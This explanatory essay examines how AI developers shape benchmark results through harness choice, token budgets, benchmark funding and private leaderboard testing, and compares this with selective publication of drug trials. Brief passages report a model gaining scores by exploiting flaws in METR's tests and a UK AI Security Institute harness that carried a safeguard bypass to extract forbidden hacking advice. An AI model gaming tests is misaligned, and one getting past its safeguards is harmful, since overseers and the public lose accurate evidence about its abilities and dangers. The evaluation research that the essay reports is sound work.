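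Whoever tests a model has to choose a harness as well as a benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games made by ARC Prize, a nonprofit. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores for OpenAI's new model in two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarizes the main points of a long conversation so that the model can continue.

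| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester could truthfully report that Astra scores 17.5% or 99.9%, depending on these two settings. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% figure.

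OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the higher figure. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's own products use both settings, so the higher score is closer to what its customers get.

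ARC Prize had kept its harness simple to expose models' weaknesses and make comparisons between companies fairer. That aim is also reasonable, because a score from a harness fitted to one company's model partly reflects the company's engineering. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores, so readers can choose the one relevant to their question.

### Choosing the rival's score

A comparison also depends on the conditions under which the rival was tested. Anthropic's model Opus 5 scores about 30% on ARC-AGI-3, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model reached 99.95% in a harness that Strands Agents makes. A chart could therefore use accurate figures to show Astra ahead of Opus 5 by 99.9% to 30%, ahead by 63% to 30%, or level with it. The first chart would be the least fair, because only Astra gets a harness that suits it. The chart showing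 them level also has a weakness, because the two models reached their high scores in different harnesses.

Developers do not always test rival models themselves. OpenAI usually takes competitors' scores from published leaderboards, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that several scores changed within hours. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15, though neither model had changed.

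OpenAI told Forlini that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance, and that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Some of the changes helped Anthropic, such as a 1.5-point gain for Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI deliberately tilted the comparison. But it shows how much room a company has to do so, since Fable's score moved by as much as the lead that OpenAI first published.

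### When a weak test suits the developer

On ARC-AGI-3, a harness that discards the model's reasoning deprives OpenAI of good publicity by lowering the model's score. In a test of hacking ability, the same harness would help the company by making the model look safer.

The budget alone can greatly affect a test's result. Testers measure it in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest budget. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at 20 of 100 break-ins. A model that managed 13 on the smaller budget would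 manage almost 21 after a 59% improvement, so the developer could avoid the safeguards by testing only on the smaller budget.

The number of attempts has a similar effect. A model that succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time will succeed at least once in twenty independent attempts 64% of the time, by the same formula used for the useless product that passed by luck. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying until one does, so the 64% is the better measure of danger. For a customer who needs working code the first time, the success rate for a single attempt is more useful. In the invented example, Heron's developer did the reverse. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success to make the danger easier to judge. If each attempt costs $50 and 5% of them work, a break-in costs $1,000 on average, which is cheap for a criminal.

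Evaluators also choose the scoring rule. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The stricter rule is better for judging whether the model can do the work, but someone worried about what a model might do to reach a goal would also want to see the disqualified runs.

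OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure and says a score that is still rising as the budget grows should count only as a lower bound. It has also asked outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own harness for programming and other long tasks.

This request makes dangerous-capability tests more reliable in one respect. Codex keeps track of a long task better than a bare connection to the model, and many users, including malicious ones, will work through it. Evaluators who used something weaker would probably report less danger than there is. The request also goes against OpenAI's narrow interest in a low score, which makes it easier to trust. Because Codex is meant as a minimum, evaluators can go further. The UK AI Security Institute did so with GPT-5.5, using Codex to build a custom harness that carried a method of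 bypassing the model's safeguards from one request to the next. The institute got forbidden hacking advice for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

Still, the request gives the developer a say in how outsiders test its models. An evaluator with little time may run only the baseline, which makes the developer's idea of a sensible minimum the whole test. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on how to get the most out of its models. That guidance can make a test stronger, but an evaluator cannot tell whether it leaves out something that would further raise a model's score on a dangerous capability. Evaluators could reduce both problems by also trying other harnesses and publishing the results of each.

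Comparisons between companies' models can also be unfair when one of the companies supplies the harness. OpenAI offers the open-source version of Codex as an example of a harness that evaluators could use for every company's models. Anyone can inspect its code, and a shared harness removes one source of unfairness. But OpenAI trains its models to work with Codex's memory features, so they may do better in Codex than models trained for something else. A drug company would have a similar advantage if it chose the dose of a rival's drug in a trial comparing the two.

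### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can gain even more influence by paying for the benchmark itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch AI had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems. Models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2%. On December 20 OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a score of just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported.

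On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. In January, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding and reported that many contributors had not known about it. Some people had also assumed that no AI company could see the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI was still finishing, and it would receive those without solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November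 announcement and received only shortly before the launch of o3. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI admitted that it had not done so consistently.

Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized in a reply to the LessWrong post and said that the institute should have negotiated harder for openness. Besiroglu added that OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. The institute's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Glazer as saying that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

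OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On April 18, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

There are innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025), meaning that the model had a great deal of computing power for each problem. OpenAI also confirmed that the public version was a different model and said that it had less computing power available, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC Prize had tested both versions on an earlier puzzle benchmark, which OpenAI did not own. The December version scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more, while the public version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. This large drop on a benchmark that ARC Prize ran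 itself makes the drop on FrontierMath less suspicious. However, the December version had trained on three quarters of the puzzle benchmark's dataset, which may account for some of its lead.

OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems could have helped it even if it kept its promise not to train on them. A developer that holds a benchmark can test each experimental version of a model on it and keep the changes that raise the score. Several commenters on the LessWrong post made this point. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development. The best check would be to run the same model, with the same amount of computing power, on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those whose solutions it lacked. If the two sets were equally hard, a much higher score on the first would suggest that access had helped, since extra computing power should raise both scores.

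Branford and Kraft conclude that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The evidence on the o3 score doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since 25% and 10% could both be honest results for two different models with different budgets. Their criticism is more convincing about fairness to competitors, because one company could study a test that its rivals could not see, while the public believed that no company could.

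Epoch AI has since changed some of its practices. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it. It also gives the test conditions, including a limit of 1 million tokens per problem, so readers can see when a developer's own score comes from a larger budget. Outside control did not guarantee quality, since Epoch AI released corrections in June 2026 for errors in 42% of the problems. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check answers and promises to offer that access on equal terms, with no exclusive deals.

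### The case for letting developers choose

Someone has to choose the dose of a drug or the harness for an AI model, and the maker often knows the product best. In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's engineers knew how their model was supposed to remember its work and could see that the harness prevented it. Heres and colleagues found that drug company trials often used better methods than independent ones, partly because the companies knew their drugs in detail. Many independent trials were too small to detect a difference between treatments. The nine in their collection had between 9 and 113 patients per group. Independent researchers can also choose a poor dose or the wrong patients.

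But a maker can share what it knows without controlling the test. Heres and colleagues suggest that a company planning a head-to-head drug trial either ask the rival drug's maker to recommend its dose or name the independent experts who chose it. AI evaluators could similarly ask each developer to recommend a harness for its own model, then run all the models themselves with the same budget. Each developer would have a reason to give good advice but would not set the conditions for its competitors. This would work less well for dangerous-capability tests, because each developer would prefer a low score for its own model. For those tests, evaluators need the developer's advice but also have to look for stronger methods themselves.

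Developers' expertise does not justify letting them choose the questions either. They know better than anyone how much electricity training their models uses, yet they reported environmental impacts in less detail in 2025 than in 2022. An interviewee at one company told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

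## Testing many versions and publishing the best score

Even on a fair benchmark that tests every model with the same harness, a developer can improve its result by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. That score will usually overstate how good the version is, because the top scorer out of many was probably partly lucky. The best evidence on this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where developers can privately test models they haven't released.

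### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents, so the organizers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each AI model a single score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. A computer then finds the set of scores that makes the actual votes most likely. On Arena's scale, leaving ties aside, the formula is:

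chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half of their battles against each other. A model with a 17-point lead wins 52% of them, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, the formula implies that A would beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. But the ranking is sound only if each score is a fair estimate of one model's strength, which is no longer true when a developer tests many versions and keeps the highest score.

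### Twenty-seven private versions from Meta

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 243 models from 42 developers on the leaderboard up to April 2025, using records of 2 million battles. Arena's public data left out private tests. To find them, the researchers ran a program from January to March 2025 that started about 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models who they were. This did not affect the rankings, because Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity.

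The researchers traced 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to a university laboratory. Another 16 Meta models appeared on Arena's separate leaderboard for prompts with images. The counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer, and Meta's total was probably unusually high because the company was about to release its Llama 4 family.

Developers could withdraw a private version or keep its score to themselves. Singh and colleagues couldn't see those scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. To find out how much a developer could gain, they submitted models made by Cohere, the company where several of them work. They entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models, either earlier ones or ones from other developers, ranked between them. They also entered two versions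 of a larger model, each of which did well on different benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, as the leaderboard's organizers then called themselves, objected that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the scores' confidence intervals overlap. Each interval extends about 21 points either way, and with that much uncertainty the scores of two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can choose between the two scores benefits from this noise. The 38-point gap between the versions of the larger model is harder to attribute to noise, which would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time, so those two versions probably differed in quality as well.

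Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticizes. Singh and colleagues disclose this and explain that they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than commercial rivals. Their interest is a good reason to check how they interpret the evidence. In its reply, LMArena disputes how much private testing raises a score and whether the rules favored large companies, but it doesn't dispute the count of 27.

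### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose a developer tests N versions of a model, and their true scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of t points. Each measured score also contains random error, because only a limited number of people voted, and this error has a standard deviation of s points. The measured scores therefore have a larger standard deviation than the true scores, √(t² + s²) points.

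If the true differences and the errors both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the best measured score exceeds the versions' average by this much:

lead of the best score = m × √(t² + s²)

Here m is the average size of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.6 for two versions, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for fifty. Luck's share of the lead equals the error's share of the total variance, s² ÷ (t² + s²), so:

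part due to luck = m × s² ÷ √(t² + s²)

If there are 27 versions and t and s are both 10 points, the best score is 28 points above the average. Luck accounts for 14 of those points, and the other 14 are a real improvement over the average version.

Singh and colleagues calculate that the error s is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 10 points after about 1,200 votes. Outsiders don't know the true spread among Meta's versions, but the formula shows that the result depends heavily on it.

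| True spread, t | Votes per version | Lead of the best of 27 | Due to luck | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,200 | 20 points | 20 | 0 |
| 10 points | 1,200 | 28 points | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 1,200 | 45 points | 9 | 36 |
| 0 points | 3,000 | 13 points | 13 | 0 |
| 10 points | 3,000 | 24 points | 7 | 17 |
| 20 points | 3,000 | 42 points | 4 | 38 |

Luck matters less when there are more votes. It also matters less when the versions differ more, because a clearly better version will usually win without it.

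The same distinction between real differences and luck explains most of the disagreement about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer testing more and more versions. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in their summary of the results, but about 50 points for twenty in their main text and appendix. The second figure is the one to rely on. If each simulated version had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 points of a 50-point gain, and the rest would come from real differences between the versions. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticizes an early version of the simulation for mixing these differences with random error.

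LMArena ran its own simulation with identical versions, so any gain had to come from luck. With fifty versions and 3,000 votes each, the gain was about 11 points. For the same case, the formula above gives 14 points, and the appendix by Singh and colleagues, which uses a rougher approximation for m, gives 18. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are therefore fairly close. With only 1,000 votes per version, the minimum that Arena now sets, the formula gives 25 points.

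### Is choosing the best version just good development?

LMArena defends private testing by saying that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." Developers do often finish with several candidates and have to choose one. In the example with 27 versions, people who use the winner get a model that is truly 14 points better than the average candidate, and nobody has reason to object to that. But the defense doesn't justify the other 14 points of the winner's lead in score, which would disappear if new voters judged the same model.

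The extra points from selection can reverse a ranking. Suppose the 27 versions average 1200, and a rival enters a single model with a true score of 1215. The top-scoring version of the 27 has a true score of about 1214 but a published score of 1228. It will typically appear 13 points ahead of the rival's model, which is slightly better.

LMArena says that every developer may test as many versions as LMArena's system can handle, and that large companies test more because they build more. By LMArena's count, Cohere had nine private tests in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This answers the charge that the organizers shut Cohere out, but larger developers still have an advantage, since a university laboratory with one finished model can't pick the best of several scores.

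The two sides also disagree about whether the organizers had kept the practice quiet. In March 2024, LMSYS, the academic group behind the leaderboard, published a policy that already let developers test unreleased models anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results privately (LMSYS, 2024). But LMArena promised in its 2025 reply to say explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests the earlier wording had not made this clear.

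Even the real part of the gain is only an improvement at giving answers that Arena's voters like. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, found Claude 3.5 to be one of the strongest models for everyday use while it ranked much lower on the leaderboard. He also noticed that some small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top.

Private tests can help a developer tune its models to Arena's voters, because each version it enters collects more of their prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. To measure the effect of training on such data, they trained three copies of a small model with different shares of it and compared each copy with one of Meta's models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of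 the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The gain did not extend to MMLU, a general knowledge test, on which the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

LMArena replies that Arena-Hard uses an AI model as the judge, so the experiment can't show how much a developer would gain with human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the measured gain, though Arena-Hard's rankings correlate closely with the live leaderboard's. A company that studies its users' questions may also simply be improving its product. The knowledge scores fell too little to show that training on Arena data did harm, but the drop is a reason not to treat a higher Arena score as evidence of greater general ability.

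### Llama 4 Maverick and Volkswagen's diesel cars

The defense of choosing the best version also assumes that the developer releases the version it tested. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download, but the model that took second place on Chatbot Arena was a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customized to appeal to human voters.

LMArena said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customization clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where that version did much worse than the experimental one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and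 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Branford and Kraft.

More votes would not have solved this problem. They reduce the role of luck in a score, but the experimental Maverick may well have deserved its high score. The problem was that it was a different model from the one people could download.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar discrepancy. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, and they published the results in 2014. Two were Volkswagens that met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted up to 35 times the limit and the other up to 20 times. Software in the cars detected official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Volkswagen admitted this to American regulators in September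 2015, after more than a year of questions.

An inspector who repeated the laboratory test would have got the same good result every time. The road tests helped expose the software because they measured the cars under normal driving conditions. Adding the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard similarly tested Meta's model in the form that people could use.

Volkswagen's conduct was far worse, because it wrote software to deceive regulators and broke the law. Meta entered a voluntary ranking with a model that had "Experimental" in its name. Outsiders also found Meta's discrepancy much sooner, because anyone could download the released model and compare it. Such a comparison is harder when a developer runs a model only on its own computers and can change it without outsiders seeing that directly.

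### The rules in 2026

The organizers, who now call the leaderboard Arena, have changed some of their rules since the dispute. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model, with no stated maximum. Testing of each version continues until it has enough votes for a stable score, at least 1,000, or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results privately. Once a model is public, the developer can no longer stop a test, and Arena will publish the score.

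Arena uses a label to account for luck in scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 Arena began marking a score as preliminary if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had proposed requiring 2,000 fresh votes, and only for developers that had tested more than ten models at once. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

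Fresh votes correct a lucky score faster if Arena drops the old votes than if it combines them with the new ones, but the policy does not specify which it does. In the example with 27 versions, luck had raised the winner's score by 14 points after 1,200 votes. If Arena combines those votes with 2,000 new ones, about 5 of those points remain, and after 12,000 new votes about 1 remains. If it drops the old votes, the extra points disappear at once, on average. Arena has dropped earlier votes at least once, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from that month onward.

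Another rule addresses the problem with Maverick. A developer can get a leaderboard score shortly before a model's general release, but must first confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. Arena still relies on the developer's word until someone notices a difference.

Singh and colleagues had also asked the organizers to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena has done neither, but it has accepted a smaller request for a public list of the models it has retired from battles. The paper found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the organizers listed only 47 as retired.

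Publishing every private score could reveal a company's plans or discourage it from testing early models. Publishing only the number of versions tested would carry less of that risk and still help readers. On average, luck adds at most m × s to the best score, however much the versions really differ. A reader who knew that a developer had tested 27 versions with 1,200 votes each could therefore allow for up to 20 points of luck before comparing its model with a rival's.

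## Unpublished drug trials and what registration changed

Trials of most new drugs produce two sets of results, one held by the regulator and one published in medical journals. A company seeking drug approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must register with the agency every trial it plans to rely on and say beforehand which outcome will decide success. After the trial, the company reports that outcome and submits the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalyze. For a long time, no law required companies to publish the same results for doctors.

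### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of trials with journal publications for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They collected the reviews of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial. If they found nothing, they wrote to the manufacturer to ask about it.

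FDA reviewers had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, which had negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published as successes and only 3 were published as failures. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 of 51 reported as successes, or 94%, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

That the 11 articles conveyed success is Turner and colleagues' own judgment, but they had firm grounds for it. Each trial had failed on the outcome that the company named in advance, and each article highlighted some other, favorable result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failed outcome altogether. (A later section takes up this kind of description, including the disputed Study 329 of an antidepressant in teenagers.)

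The researchers measured how much better the drugs looked as a result by comparing effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs' advantage over placebo was 2.5 points in the FDA's files and 3.3 points in the journals. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals, by between 11% and 69%.

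Unpublished trials account for more of this inflation than favorable write-ups do. The FDA's figures give an effect of 0.31 for all the trials and 0.37 for the published ones alone. The way the articles reported the published trials raised it further, to 0.41.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Small size alone does not explain why the trials went unpublished, since they had a median of 146 patients, compared with 153 for the published ones.

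In 2022, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| Other trials that journals openly reported as unsuccessful | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
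| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Reporting clearly improved, though inflation fell less when measured as a proportion of the drugs' effect. The newer drugs had a smaller effect to begin with, so the journals still overstated it by 21%, compared with 32% for the older drugs.

All of the remaining inflation came from two drugs. Five of the seven trials of vilazodone were never published in a journal, and its effect size was 0.28 in the journals but 0.16 in the FDA's files. Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine were published only in a joint article, which reported a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the two trials and found no significant benefit. The analysis in the article used a different method of handling patients who dropped out. For the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, the results in the journals matched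 those in the FDA's files.

In a second analysis of only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the effect was 0.33 in both sources, so the inflation disappeared. This does little to clear the companies of selective publication, because the agency approves the doses that did well in trials, and counting only those doses drops many of the failures that the journals had left out. The update also covers only 30 trials, too few to conclude much about other drugs.

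### Vioxx and the reporting of harm

Both antidepressant studies measured benefits, and there is much less evidence on how often companies withhold evidence of harms. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the 2017 review mentioned earlier, found only four papers that compared reported harms in sponsored and independent studies. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to have favorable results on harm, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they may have been anywhere from about a third less likely to almost three times as likely to have such results.

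The best-known case is Vioxx, Merck's brand name for the painkiller rofecoxib. In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller, but they had more heart attacks. The article based its heart attack rates on 17 cases with Vioxx and 4 with naproxen. It did not count three more patients on Vioxx who had heart attacks. Including them would have made the ratio 5 to 1 instead of about 4 to 1. In December 2005 the journal's editors wrote in an expression of concern that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases months before publication.

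Merck answered that the three heart attacks came after the trial's planned cut-off date for cardiovascular events, and that it had reported them to the FDA. A cut-off fixed in advance normally stops a company from ending the count at a convenient moment. But this trial had two cut-offs, and it counted stomach problems, where Vioxx did well, for about a month longer than heart attacks.

Merck also had an explanation for the heart attacks that the article did report. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could have arisen because naproxen protected the heart. That was possible in 2000, but it became much harder to believe in September 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

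The three missing cases made the danger look smaller to doctors than it looked to the FDA, much as the journals had made antidepressants look better. Even without those cases, 17 against 4 was a warning, and Merck's explanation probably did more to reassure doctors than the omission did.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

Across medicine, the Cochrane review found favorable results and conclusions about 1.3 times as often in sponsored studies as in others, a gap that standard quality checks did not explain. It also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones.

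A company can reply that its trials succeed more often because it tests better drugs. Few firms would spend tens of millions of dollars on a trial that they expected to fail. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) found in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* that 364 of 409 industry-funded trials, or 89%, favored the sponsor's product, and the same reply applies to that result. They also studied only the most cited trials, and doctors may cite successes more than failures, so the 89% does not measure bias.

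Different parties often test the same two psychiatric drugs against each other, which allowed Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, to separate the effect of the sponsor from the effect of the drug. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them. In three trials with other funding, it came out ahead once. If Effexor's results depended only on the drug, it should have done about as well whoever paid for the trial.

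Another pair shows how the calculation works. When the maker of paroxetine was involved in a trial against placebo, 47% of patients on the drug responded and 31% of those on placebo did, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship on this pair is therefore 14 points. Oostrom combined such comparisons across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, using a regression that in simplified form is:

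reported advantage of a drug = its usual advantage in that pairing + β × S + adjustments + chance

S is 1 if the drug's maker was involved in the trial and 0 if not. The first term includes the quality of the drug and the weakness of its rival, and is the same for every trial of the pair, so β is the sponsorship effect.

Oostrom estimates β at 0.17 standard deviations, about half of a drug's average advantage over the weakest treatment in its trial, which was 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial. The estimate of β rose to 0.25 when the comparison was between trials funded by rival companies, each of which wanted a different drug to win, and fell to 0.10 when larger trials were given more weight.

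Oostrom found that industry does fund more effective drugs and also tests them against weaker competitors. Simple comparisons like Cochrane's therefore mix the effects of these choices with bias. A substantial effect of industry funding remains after accounting for both choices.

Timing could still inflate the estimate, because companies run more of the early trials, and a drug that reaches the market may have had lucky early results that later trials fail to repeat. Adjusting for the years since approval lowered the estimate only from 0.17 to 0.14.

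#### How much comes from unpublished trials

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to publication bias, meaning that trials with favorable results are more likely to be published. For sponsored drugs, a result one standard deviation better raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points. For drugs without a sponsor in the trial, the increase was about 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors or journals were responsible for disappointing trials going unpublished. If journals had been rejecting these trials regardless of who ran them, independent trials should have shown the same pattern, so the difference suggests that sponsors were responsible.

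How much of the sponsorship effect publication bias explains depends on how many trials are missing. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them to the published ones cut the effect by 20%. Many more must exist, because only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the data, or about one in four. If each of the 77 represents four similar trials, the effect falls by about 50%. If the whole dataset, including the published trials, contains only a quarter of all suitable trials, and the missing ones resemble the 77, the effect falls by about 90%.

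The 90% figure therefore depends on counting each known unpublished trial 19 times. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation with large margins of error. It is good evidence that publication bias matters a great deal, but it only weakly supports any specific share.

Sponsored and other trials of the same pair had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients. Oostrom estimated that these features and patients' characteristics together explained only 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the confidence interval reaches 45%. The data also omitted some things a sponsor can arrange, such as how closely staff monitored patients. The finding does not rule out the dosing problems that Heres and colleagues suspected in antipsychotic trials, because antipsychotics made up only about a quarter of the sample. For antipsychotics alone, the estimated sponsorship effect was 0.09, which is too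 uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The 0.17 may not apply to heart drugs or cancer drugs. Psychiatric trials rely on an observer's rating of the patient, which leaves more room for judgment than a blood test or a count of deaths. But doctors find it hard to predict who will respond to a psychiatric drug, so companies may have less scope to pick favorable patients than in other fields. The method also needs drugs that several parties have tested, which in practice means older ones. In Oostrom's data, no pair of drugs that still lacked generic competition had trials both with and without the maker's involvement.

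### Dropping weak drugs between trials

Companies can also accumulate favorable results without hiding anything, by abandoning drugs that do badly in early trials. Phase II trials look for signs that a drug works, usually in small groups of patients. Phase III trials are larger, and regulators rely on them most when deciding whether to approve a drug. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examined the main outcomes of both phases in the US government's trial registry. For industry, 45.7% of phase II results and 70.6% of phase III results were statistically significant. For universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside industry, about 35% were significant in both phases.

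Sensible decisions about which drugs to test further would produce some of the jump, even though it looks suspicious. Suppose 100 drugs finish phase II and 46 of them have significant results. The companies take forward 60% of the 46 and 20% of the other 54, or about 28 drugs with significant results and 11 without. If every drug then repeats its earlier result, 72% of the phase III trials succeed. This selection saves the companies money and spares patients from pointless trials.

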